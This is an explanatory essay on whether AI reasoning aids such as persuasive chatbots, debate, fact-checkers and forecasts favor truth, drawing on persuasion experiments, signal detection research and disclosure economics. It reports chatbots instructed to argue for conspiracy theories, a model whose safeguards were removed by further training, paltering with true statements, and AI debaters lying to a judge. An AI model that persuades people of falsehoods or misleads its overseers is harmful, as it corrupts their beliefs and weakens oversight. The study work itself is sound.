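# Asymmetric tools: whether AI reasoning aids favor truth over falsehood

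## What does it mean for a reasoning tool to favor truth?

A reasoning tool is anything that helps people decide what to believe or helps them argue for what they already believe, such as a debate format, a fact-checking service or a chatbot that explains evidence. An asymmetric tool gives more help to someone defending a true claim than to someone defending a false one. A symmetric tool helps both equally. The distinction dates from 2017 and at first concerned arguments between people. It now also matters in practice to people who build AI systems, which can write arguments, check claims and hold long conversations at very little cost.

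Most of these AI tools run on large language models, which Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe as machine learning models that learn to predict patterns in how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words or more. Developers then train them further to draw particular reactions from users. Jones and Bergen think it plausible that this combination makes the models very good at producing persuasive text, or that developers could train them to be. Neither kind of training guarantees that the text will be more persuasive when its claims are true.

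### Weapons that work for either side

The terms come from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Alexander, 2017) responds to two writers, Tim Harford and Nathan Robinson, who doubted that facts and logic alone change many minds. Harford favored compelling stories and science documentaries, and Robinson favored rhetoric and emotional appeal. Alexander objected that the other side can use the same methods. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who survived thanks to research that the tobacco industry paid for. Alexander assumed that if the filmmakers are equally good, both films will convince viewers, whatever the facts about smoking.

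He called such methods symmetric weapons. His clearest example was violence, since a punch lands just as hard whoever throws it. Another was rhetoric, which worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. He considered logical debate an asymmetric weapon. In ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, the side that is right can present stronger evidence and cite more experts, and logic done right "can only prove things that are true". Alexander did not tell people to give up symmetric weapons, but he thought that those who rely on them "win by coincidence", because they happened to have the better speaker that year. Over many contests, he expected them to win about half the time.

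Alexander argued that when the better cause wins a war because more people will fight for it, its advantage comes from the earlier persuasion that produced the larger army, not from violence. Similarly, a software tool can have a good record because honest people use it more often or more skillfully than dishonest people do, even if the tool itself does not favor truth. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a likely case. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible organizations tend to have more of. As AI takes over the development work, the scarce resource becomes computing power, which is "more symmetrically available". Responsible organizations' advantage would then shrink, even if trackers worked the same way as before.

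Alexander's claim about logic depends heavily on its being "done right", and his minimum standards for a productive debate were demanding. Both people must have chosen to talk, respect each other, accept that they may be wrong, have no audience cheering them on, and stick to an agreed subject. He granted that ideal conditions "may or may not ever happen in real life", and that even good debate is slow, reaches few people and wins only partial victories. Doing logic right must also include getting the premises right, because a debater can reason validly from a false premise to a false conclusion. In most real disputes, that is the laborious part. The essay gives a reason to expect some advantage for the true side when conditions are good. Experiments are needed to show how large that advantage is in an ordinary argument, or whether it exists there at all. Alexander himself later wondered whether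 reasoned debate sometimes favors the false side.

His phrase "the good guys" also conflates being morally right with being factually right. Only factual truth matters in calling a reasoning tool asymmetric. The asymmetry can favor either side. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on a forum devoted to reasoning, notes Davis Kingsley's warning that some methods favor the wrong one. For instance, a tool that reduced every dispute to one line might well favor a simple falsehood over a complicated truth. So a tool's truth advantage, meaning how much further it moves people toward a claim when the claim is true than when it is false, can be negative.

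### Asymmetric persuasion

Lukas Finnveden applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means roughly the processes by which people and societies come to know things. He uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" to compare how capable an AI is of persuading people of true things with how capable it is of persuading people of anything. He wants the first to be high relative to the second, because it is typically better for people to believe true things than false ones.

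Asymmetric persuasion, in Finnveden's sense, depends on how well a tool persuades people of true claims relative to false ones. Suppose one chatbot moves its listeners 12 points toward true claims and 10 points toward false ones, on a 100-point scale of belief, while another moves them 8 points toward true claims and 2 toward false ones. An honest teacher would get more out of the first chatbot, but someone who has to release one to the public, without knowing who will use it or for what, has reason to prefer the second. Doubling a model's persuasive power for true and false claims alike makes it better at conveying truths but no more asymmetric.

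Finnveden suggested that the tilt toward truth could come from the listener's side. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI help. If that work succeeds, people could become more skeptical of an AI's bare assertions while still believing a conclusion that the AI had broken into parts, some of which they had spot-checked. He added that developers would have to look for methods that lead people toward truth, "rather than just indiscriminately iterating" on persuasion. He also proposed a test in which a hostile team makes an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as it can, and experimenters check whether the people taking its advice notice.

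His evidence that AI already favored truth was a single test, Web of Lies, in which models from early 2024 seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than false ones. Later experiments with newer models and longer conversations are much less reassuring.

### Why builders need to know

A good explainer finds the point where her listener is stuck, picks a memorable example, answers the objection before it comes up and leaves out whatever would distract. A person defending a falsehood needs the same skills, and leaving things out may help him most. An AI system that reasons and explains well may therefore also mislead well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use". Finnveden had written earlier, in *Project ideas*, that AI systems might earn trust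 by correctly answering questions they had never seen, but he also expected them to become significantly better than humans at persuasion.

Developers who want a reasoning tool to favor truth may still build one that favors persuasion. As Finnveden observed, it is easier to find out whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true, and training tends to follow the easier measurement. Forethought makes this point about tools for conceptual research, where there are no known answers to check against and people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an idea has clarified something or merely satisfied them. Rewarding these tools for whatever users find helpful could easily train them to persuade. The problem is less severe in forecasting, because events eventually show which predictions were right.

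An organization with an agenda could also offer a reasoning aid that looks neutral but is designed to steer its users, and Forethought worries that early trust is hard to dislodge. Anyone who builds a reasoning aid therefore has to ask both what it will do under their control and what building it will make easier for others.

### Technique, product and model

People who say that a tool favors truth may be referring to a technique of argument, a finished product, or the model or code beneath the product. Cross-examination and citing sources are techniques. A product is what the user interacts with, including its instructions, refusals and choice of topics. The underlying model or code is more general, and other people may be able to use it for other purposes. Each of the three can be symmetric or asymmetric, whether or not the others are.

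The conspiracy experiments show that a few lines of instruction can turn a symmetric product into an asymmetric one without changing the model. Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for or against the theory. With OpenAI's standard GPT-4o and permission to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against, a difference in size well within chance. The theories were overwhelmingly false, so on average the chatbot was about as effective at promoting false beliefs as at correcting them. In another experiment with the same model, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot then raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered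 it by 11.0 when it argued against. The difference arose partly because the chatbot sometimes refused to argue for the theory at all.

Whoever controls the instructions can delete them. Sometimes the tilt toward truth is in the model itself. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly argued against the conspiracy theories even when the researchers told it to argue for them. But further training can remove a model's safeguards, and Costello and colleagues ran one experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all of its safeguards this way. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and offers only a truth-constrained chatbot has therefore released something different from a company that publishes its model for anyone to modify, even if the two chatbots behave identically at launch.

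A technique that favors truth can also be used in a way that misleads. There is a strong case that checking claims against good sources is asymmetric, but a service that checked only one political party's statements could get every verdict right and still give its readers a lopsided picture of who lies. So even if fact-checking favors truth as a technique, that doesn't show that any particular fact-checker does.

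### Possible use and equal usefulness

Showing that a tool is symmetric, or equally useful for truth and falsehood, takes a comparison. Similar people would have to use the same tool with similar effort, one group working with true claims and the other with false ones. A critic who finds one person using a tool to spread a falsehood has shown only that such use is possible, which is true of nearly everything, including libraries and spreadsheets. Defenders of a tool make the same mistake when they point to its honest users, because a symmetric tool can also serve truth.

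The truth-constrained chatbot is a clear example of the difference. It still moved people toward conspiracy theories, by 4.6 points on average, so a propagandist could find it useful, but it was more than twice as effective at moving people away from them. Evasion works in a similar way. In an article on how AI could help or harm public understanding, Forethought imagines readers who browse with software that highlights manipulative language. Politicians would respond with subtler language, but Forethought still expects a clear net gain, because getting rid of crude manipulation is already worth a lot. This is a guess about an imagined world, but the net effect is the right quantity to estimate.

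How much people use the tool for each purpose also matters to a decision, because a tool that favors truth in each use can still do harm overall if people use it much more to promote falsehoods. Based on the figures for the truth-constrained chatbot, propagandists would cancel the advantage if they held about two and a half conversations for every one held by debunkers. This estimate crudely assumes that effects add up across a population.

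### The tools in question

A persuasive chatbot argues for a position in conversation with one person, tailoring its evidence to what that person says. It is the clearest case of the worry that a reasoning tool might not favor truth, because a developer can make the same system argue for a true claim or a false one by changing its instructions.

Automatic checkers accept or reject work by fixed rules. A proof checker, for example, verifies each step of a mathematical proof, and a set of tests runs a program to see whether it gives the right outputs. An author's eloquence doesn't affect the result, although someone still has to decide what to check.

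In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's errors, and they often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer, right or wrong, without an opponent.

AI fact-checkers look into a claim and give a verdict or add missing context. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes something like the social network X's Community Notes, but for the whole internet. On X, these notes appear beside a post when enough readers from across the political spectrum find them helpful.

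Source tracing follows a claim, figure or image back to its origin and shows what it passed through on the way. Forethought considers this record, known as provenance, hard to fake, so it counts such tools as favoring the defense against deception.

Scored forecasts give probabilities for future events and are graded once the outcome is known. Forethought outlines a related service that would collect public figures' past predictions and compare them with what happened, so that people would see a warning about a confident pundit with a poor record.

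## How is a truth advantage measured?

Suppose a tool argues for one side of a question. Let E_T be the average number of points it moves people toward its side when that side is true, and E_F the same average when its side is false. The truth advantage is E_T − E_F. Of the two chatbots imagined earlier, the first moved listeners 12 points when its side was true and 10 when it was false, so its truth advantage is 2 points. The second moved them 8 and 2 points, so its advantage is 6. E_F can be negative, as it was for GPT-5.2, which lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 14 points when Costello and colleagues told it to promote them.

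### Choosing the side by chance

Measuring E_T and E_F requires a randomized experiment because, in a tool's ordinary use, people who defend true claims and people who defend false ones differ in topic, effort and audience. Each participant rates a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The experimenter randomly assigns the tool to argue for or against the claim, and the participant rates it again afterward. Topic, model and effort are the same on both sides, so with enough participants, any difference between the two sides' averages must come from which side the tool argued.

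The conspiracy experiments followed this plan closely. The instructions for the two sides mirrored each other, and the researchers admitted only people who had rated their theory between 25 and 75. This left participants room to move in either direction and avoided comparing convinced believers with convinced skeptics. They did not include a control group that received no persuasion, because in earlier experiments of this kind people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated had hardly changed their minds.

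The weak point is the choice of claims. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. If people are easier to talk into a claim than out of one, such data would hide a truth advantage. If they are harder to talk into one, the data would show an advantage that doesn't exist. A study can avoid this by including true claims as well and having the tool argue for and against both true and false claims. E_T then averages the cases where the tool supports a truth or attacks a falsehood, and E_F averages the opposite cases. If people are generally easier to talk into claims, that adds equally to both averages and cancels out when they are compared.

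Researchers must also decide whether to count refusals. In the experiment with the truth instruction, the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. With those conversations included, the truth advantage was about 6 points, which describes what users would actually encounter. Among comparable conversations in which the chatbot complied, the advantage was about 3 points, which is closer to a measure of how persuasive the arguments were.

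Quiz questions have known answers, which makes it easy to test both true and false claims, but they introduce a different problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. For each question, a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

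That gap of 43 points doesn't by itself measure the truth advantage, because it includes everyone who would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose people working alone would get 60% right. Claude's arguments then added 28.6 points for right answers and 5.7 for wrong ones. If people alone would get 80% right, the same results mean 8.6 points for right answers and 25.7 for wrong ones, and the tool favors falsehood. The effects are equal if people alone get about 71% right. The experiment therefore needed a control group, the fifth of quiz takers who had no persuader. Compared with them, people did better when Claude argued for right answers and worse when it argued for wrong ones. Even with a control group, easy questions leave little room for a truthful persuader to help, so a fair test needs questions on which people start out unsure.

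### Why equal effects do not settle the social effect

E_T and E_F describe a single use, so the effect on a whole population also depends on the mix of uses. If a share p of uses serve the truth, the average movement toward the truth per use is

p·E_T − (1 − p)·E_F

which is positive only when p is greater than E_F / (E_T + E_F). For the chatbot with effects of 12 and 10 points, this break-even share is 10/22, or about 45%. For the one with effects of 8 and 2 points it is 20%. A perfectly symmetric tool breaks even at one half, so it does good if most of its use is honest and harm if most of it isn't. If 70% of uses serve the truth and both effects are 10 points, people end up 4 points closer to the truth per use.

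We can also use the formula to compare the two chatbots. If 90% of uses are honest, the stronger one moves people 9.8 points toward the truth on average and the weaker one 7.0. At 40% honest use, the stronger one moves them 1.2 points away from the truth, while the weaker one still moves them 2 points toward it. The stronger chatbot has the better average effect only when more than two-thirds of uses are honest.

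In practice, p is the hardest of these numbers to find. It has to count people reached rather than accounts opened, and it can shift after release, since a tool that is good at persuading people of falsehoods will attract users who want to do that. The formula also gives every point of belief equal weight, which is wrong when one claim is about a vaccine and another is about a celebrity.

### Better judgment or more doubt

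Some tools, such as warning labels and courses in spotting fake news, change how people treat everything they read afterward instead of arguing for a side. They are meant to improve discernment, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones. But they may only change people's response bias, their general lean toward believing or doubting. For example, someone who decides to believe nothing will reject every false headline, but also every true one.

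Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to research on radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane. Headlines can be placed on a line according to how true they seem to a reader. The true headlines form one bell curve and the false ones form another, lower on the line, and the two curves overlap. The reader believes every headline above some cut-off. Discernment is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The position of the cut-off reflects response bias. A reader who raises the cut-off believes fewer headlines of both kinds without getting any better at telling true from false.

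To calculate d′, one converts the share of true headlines that people believe and the share of false ones into positions on a standard bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A share of 50% sits at 0, 60% at 0.25 and 35% at −0.39. Suppose that after a course, belief in true headlines falls from 60% to 50% and belief in false ones from 50% to 35%. Then d′ rises from about 0.25 to 0.39, so people have become somewhat better at telling true headlines from false ones. They have also become more suspicious and now reject half of the true headlines instead of 40%.

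The bell curves are needed because the gap between belief in true and false headlines, which grew from 10 points to 15, can grow even when discernment hasn't changed. In the second case below, readers start out believing nearly everything and then simply raise their cut-off.

| | Believe true headlines | Believe false headlines | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course, before | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.25 |
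| Course, after | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 0.39 |
| Doubt alone, before | 95% | 74% | 21 points | 1.0 |
| Doubt alone, after | 74% | 36% | 38 points | 1.0 |

The simple formula for d′ assumes that both curves have the same width. When people rate headlines on a scale, researchers can avoid this assumption by using each point on the scale as a cut-off and plotting the share of true headlines rated above it against the share of false headlines rated above it. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every true headline above every false one.

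### The argument over fake-news games

In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a following as a producer of fake news and learning tricks such as impersonation and trolling. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Their designers call this approach inoculation because a small dose of misinformation is supposed to build resistance to misinformation outside the game. In early experiments, players trusted false headlines less after playing. For some of those experiments, researchers left ratings of true headlines out of the main analysis or didn't report them.

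Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the data from five of these papers and calculated discernment and response bias separately. Discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 among people who had played Tetris or done nothing, a difference well within chance. The shift toward doubt was 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The largest original study, with more than 13,000 players, did show a small gain in discernment. But its true headlines came from major world news, and many people already had no doubt about them, so only the invented false headlines left much room for ratings to fall.

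The reanalysis is strong evidence that the games made people more suspicious. It is weaker evidence for its title's claim that they "do not improve" discernment, because the margin of error around the difference was wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. But new data also suggested little or no improvement. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams repeat one of the early experiments with more true tweets. In all four, playing the game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones.

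Inoculation researchers replied in 2025 with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues). It applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments on videos as well as games, with 37,025 participants, and found that both improved discernment and neither made people more suspicious overall. Stafford moved somewhat toward their view but noticed that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them would not remove it.

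Two months later, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) tested one of the most favorable results. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya had found a clear gain in discernment among 1,002 people in India, but everyone had seen one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants. Discernment did not improve, even among those who saw the headlines in the original order. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and each set had only two true headlines and six false ones.

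That imbalance is common in this research. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* raises the possibility that some of the general skepticism in these experiments comes from their design. People who see mostly false items may reasonably start to doubt the rest. On present evidence, inoculation probably improves judgment a little on the kind of material its designers test, but it is still unclear whether it does so on ordinary news.

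Other interventions have the same side effect as games. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting bad information or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers tested a familiar version of each intervention and one they had redesigned to cause less doubt about true information. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

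In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician behind a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered them by 0.14 and 0.13. In both the United States and Poland, four of the six treatments reduced belief in true statements, and the redesigned versions did no better than the old ones. Only the American fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false statements, and the news coverage narrowed it in Poland. Hoes and colleagues found no significant effects in Hong Kong. Five statements are very few to judge by, and when the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

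### What "accuracy rose" can hide

Developers often report a single number, the share of questions that people get right with a tool's help. This number depends heavily on the mix of questions. In the course example, accuracy rises from 55% to 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines, but falls from 59% to 51.5% if nine headlines in ten are true. The course raises accuracy only when fewer than 60% of the headlines are true. Hoes and colleagues make the same point about ordinary life, where most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a little extra doubt about everything can do more harm than good.

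Accuracy can also be high because the tool happened to be honest during the test. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a procedure in which an AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. This would score very well with current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the choice on a sample of school math problems. But the procedure gives the judge no protection against a model that lies.

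One proposed measure is how much more an AI persuades a judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when that answer is true, minus the same logarithm when it is false. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Because the experimenter makes the AI argue both sides, the AI's own preference for honesty doesn't raise the score.

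The judge's prior knowledge still affects the score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of this score that runs from −2 to 2 in a small trial on 100 school math problems, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. The score was 1.229 when the judge read an argument for one answer and 1.235 when it read no argument, so the high score with an argument is not evidence that such arguments favor the truth.

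## Why might truth win an argument, and when would it lose?

Alexander expected logic to favor the right side because that side has better evidence. Economists and psychologists have since worked out in more detail when this advantage should appear. It depends largely on what the audience can check and who else is present.

### Silence as bad news

In a simple model, a seller knows how good his product is and a buyer doesn't. The seller can prove the quality or keep quiet, but he can't lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law punishes false advertising. Quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally likely, and the buyer buys more when she expects the product to be better. If every seller kept quiet, she would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving it. Once they do, she expects a 2 from those who stay quiet, so sellers with a 3 also do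 better by proving it.

| Quality of sellers still silent | Quality the buyer expects from silence | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Economists call this unraveling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that it happens even if the salesman has many pieces of data and can be as vague as he likes, for instance by saying that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard. The buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows, so the salesman gains nothing by being vague. Milgrom credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

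The seller can be entirely selfish, but the buyer has to know that there is evidence to ask for. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half of all sellers never had their product tested, and that she can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding a result. The unraveling then stops partway. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 show their results, those with a 1 or 2 hide theirs, and a buyer who sees no result expects about 2.6. She therefore values the worst product at more than twice its true quality and undervalues the untested ones, which average 3.

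Limited attention also weakens the result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller shows his most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he showed. This doesn't fool her on average, but she learns less than he could have told her. A chatbot that can draw on thousands of true facts is in a similar position when it talks to someone who will read only ten of them. However, a real reader may forget to allow for the less favorable facts it left out.

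Unraveling can also fail when the buyer has few options. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the seller of an excellent product may not mind passing for a mediocre one if the buyer will buy either way. Suppose a buyer buys one unit only if she expects a quality of at least 3.5. Sellers with anything from 2 to 5 can all truthfully state that their product is "at least a 2". Those four levels average 3.5, so she buys, although she would have refused a 2 or a 3 if she had known. Voting for a candidate and convicting a defendant are also yes-or-no choices. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) likewise concludes that full disclosure may not be the only relevant outcome, even when the sender can prove any true fact.

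### A rival who wants the facts out

Few audiences are as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition could protect someone less shrewd. For example, a naive buyer might assume a product is a 3 whenever she hears nothing about it. The seller has a rival who has seen the same test result and who loses whenever the seller gains. The seller shows her the result if the product is a 4 or a 5, and the rival shows her if it is a 1 or a 2, so she learns the truth without having to be suspicious of anyone.

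The general finding was that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is generally not enough if she isn't. It can make up for her naivety when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings she needs both competing sources and a skeptical attitude. According to an encyclopedia article, *Paul Milgrom*, adversarial litigation leads a naive decision maker to the truth when both sides are equally well informed, both can get verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them prefers the decision she would reach if she knew everything. Two cigarette companies competing for the same smoker don't meet the last condition, because neither gains by bringing up cancer.

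So adding more voices is not a safe remedy by itself. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some research in which competition increased disclosure and some in which it reduced it. In the paper's own model, whatever one persuader gains, the others lose, and there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything. Each persuader can reveal the whole truth, so none will accept less than the truth would bring her, and because the gains sum to zero, none can get more. The formal game of AI debate relies on a similar opposition of interests.

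### Answers that people can recognize

Psychologists have also studied whether a group will adopt the right answer when one member has it. In a 1986 study of groups solving mathematical problems, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis argued that this depends on what they called demonstrability. The members must share a system of ideas, such as the rules of algebra, and have enough information to solve the problem. The member who is right needs the ability, time and motivation to show why. The others need to know enough to recognize a correct solution, even if they couldn't have found it. When all these conditions hold, a single correct member can persuade the group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

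A group can be right far more often when truth wins its arguments. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of solving a problem alone, independently of the others. If truth wins, the group succeeds whenever at least one member has the answer, which happens 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the time. If the group goes with the majority instead, it is right 16% of the time.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to recognize, such as the factors of a large number or the page a quotation appears on. An AI system can show that these answers are correct even to a listener who knows far less than it does. Showing that a tax reform will raise wages is much harder, because the listener may not share the system's concepts or know enough to recognize a good answer.

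The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more hopeful about listeners. In their theory, human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. People are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, because the other person will supply the objections. They are more careful when they evaluate someone else's argument, because accepting a bad one could harm them. If this is right, it is better to have people judge a dispute between others than to ask them to work out an answer alone.

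The main criticism is that people are also biased when they evaluate arguments. They look hard for flaws in a case against something they believe and let a similar case in its favor pass. The Scholar's Stage's *Reason is for Stabbing* presents a darker reading of the theory by the writer Rees, who draws on Mercier and Sperber to argue that rhetorical tricks, such as dismissing an argument because of who is making it, are a fundamental part of human behavior. Mercier and Sperber's account therefore suggests that truth has an advantage mostly when the people judging an argument have no stake in the answer, and in much of politics they do have one.

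### Honest evidence, carefully chosen

Even a judge who has no stake in the outcome and reasons perfectly can gain nothing from honest evidence. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrated this with a prosecutor who wants convictions. Thirty percent of the defendants he brings to court are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to order but must report the result in full.

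Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30%. So the prosecutor orders an imperfect one, which flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 guilty ones and 30 innocent ones. Each flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60.

The investigation is worth nothing to the judge, even though she knows how it works and reasons correctly about it. Convicting everyone it flags produces 30 mistakes, the same number as acquitting everyone. Yet the investigation has a large truth advantage, because it raises the chance of conviction by 100 points when the defendant is guilty and by 43 when he is innocent. By the formula for the break-even share, it helps only if more than 43/143, or 30%, of defendants are guilty, and exactly 30% are. The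 two shares match because the prosecutor added false alarms until one more would have made the judge ignore the investigation.

Milgrom's buyer protected herself by distrusting silence, but this prosecutor is never silent. He chooses what to investigate before he knows what he will find. Titova and Zhang show that a persuader doesn't always need to commit himself in advance like this. If the decision maker has two options and the cases vary by fine degrees, a persuader who already knows the facts can do as well by choosing which true statements to make. An instruction to state only truths, like the one in the conspiracy experiments, doesn't rule out such selection, or paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A defense lawyer who could order her own investigation would help the judge much more than such an instruction.

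### When a convincing argument proves little

Alexander has described being a judge who can't recognize the better reply. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalled reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He concluded that he was "just gullible in the field of ancient history" and decided to believe the professors.

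He defended this as sound probability. Suppose that one in ten of the strange theories a person meets is true, and that both true and false theories come with a convincing case 90% of the time. Hearing a convincing case for a theory then leaves the probability that it is true at 10%. If only 30% of the false theories came with a convincing case, the probability would rise to 25%. An AI system that can write a convincing case for anything moves its readers closer to the first situation, where it is sensible to ignore arguments.

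Someone who ignores all surprising arguments also ignores the true ones. Alexander thought that ignoring them was a useful safety valve for most people most of the time, though he still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects. He also thought that only people who take arguments seriously can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. So a symmetric tool may not be neutral in the long run, because if people learn from it to discount arguments in general, they will keep believing whatever they already believed.

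### Sound habits that nobody can defend

In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander raised the worse possibility that debate could systematically favor the wrong side. He argued that even if unlimited thought would lead to the truth, more thought need not always bring people closer to it. If the easy arguments mostly favor the wrong answer and the hard ones the right answer, people who study a question will get more wrong before they get more right.

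Many of his examples are habits that people can't justify. Autistic people often make repetitive movements, such as flapping their hands, and can rarely explain why. A psychiatrist can easily argue a patient into admitting that the movements do more harm than good, and the patient then keeps making them somewhere else. There are decent neurological theories of how the movements help, but most patients don't know them, so they lose the argument even though they are right.

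Other true claims lose because they take too long to explain. Alexander favored paying members of the US Congress and other top officials about $1 million a year. This would cost each taxpayer around $2, and he thought that slightly better decisions on trillion-dollar questions would repay it many times over. He expected to lose the argument on Twitter to anyone who asked why he wanted to enrich millionaires while single mothers go hungry.

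His largest example was socialism in Britain around 1900. He said most leading intellectuals supported it decades before economists worked out the best arguments against it, while ordinary people resisted it for reasons like king, country and tradition. He admitted that it is hard to tell whether those reasons were right by coincidence, and that the example depends on the reader agreeing that socialism was a mistake.

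Hoffman (2019), in *Reason isn't magic*, recounts a related story people tell about the limits of reason. South Americans who had long eaten manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, prepared it with slow, elaborate steps that seemed to have no purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people who ate a lot of it over many years got sick in a way that was hard to trace. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* similarly argues that if some clever person had reasoned out how to make the arrows used by hunter-gatherers in Tierra del Fuego, clever European explorers should have been able to do so too.

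Critics of these stories reply that people probably did develop such methods by observing, experimenting and passing on what worked. They think the mistake was to discard the results of earlier reasoning, and that the solution is to find out why a practice exists. I think this reply weakens the case against reason but doesn't solve the problem for debate formats.

The person who worked out the method may be long dead, and the person defending it today can't give the reasons for it. An AI model that can draw on the neurological theories could supply the argument the patient lacks, so people might use a reasoning aid to reduce this handicap as easily as to exploit it.

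### The cost of answering

The quarrel over congressional pay is also an example of how a false claim can take less effort to make than to refute. The programmer Alberto Brandolini joked that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. His "law" isn't a measurement, but refuting plausibly does take more work, since someone who invents a statistic can skip the research needed to refute it.

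AI reduces the work of both making false claims and refuting them, and the result depends on which parts of that work it speeds up. Suppose inventing a false statistic takes six minutes and refuting it takes an hour. If AI makes both a hundred times faster, the ratio is still ten to one, but a refutation now takes 36 seconds and may reach readers before they share the claim. If half of the refuter's hour goes to phone calls that AI can't speed up, the ratio rises to about 500 to one. Refuters can save work by attaching the same answer to every copy of a claim, though liars can respond by having AI write many variations.

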